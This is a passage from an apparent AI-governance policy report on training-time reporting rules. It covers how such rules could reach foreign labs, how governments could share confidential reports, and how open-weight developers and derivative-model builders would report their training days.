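Confidential filing with delayed publication offers the most benefit for the risk. If courts or legislators block publishing each company's figures, publishing ranges is a reasonable substitute, provided that the regulator still receives each lab's dates.

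### Labs abroad and open-weight developers

A national rule could apply to any company that sells access to its models in that country, as the EU's does, and to all of that company's training, wherever it takes place. Otherwise a lab could avoid reporting a run by moving it to a foreign subsidiary. The country could not enforce the rule against a lab with no customers, staff or chips there. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that cloud providers, investors and customers could require labs to accept supervision as a condition of doing business with them. This would put pressure on some foreign labs, but not on one that owned its chips and had its own government's support.

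Governments could also exchange reports. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies from around the world promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, information about frontier risks that they could not publish. The G7 scheme offers another channel, but none of its first 24 submissions came from China. For labs that don't report, a regulator could publish outside estimates of their training times, clearly marked as unverified. These would be much less accurate than audited dates, and comparing the two directly could make a foreign lab look faster or slower than it was.

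Companies that release their models' weights can report the same dates as other companies, since publishing the weights does not change how they trained the model. Supervision is harder after release, because thousands of people may modify the model outside any single company. A developer that builds on the model should report only its own substantial training and name the model it started from. If a company spent 20 days post-training somebody else's open model, it would report 20 days and link to the original developer's entry, if there was one. Most hobbyists would fall far below the threshold. If volunteers in many countries trained a large model together, with no company in charge, a regulator could ask them to publish the dates but would have no obvious party to penalise if they refused.
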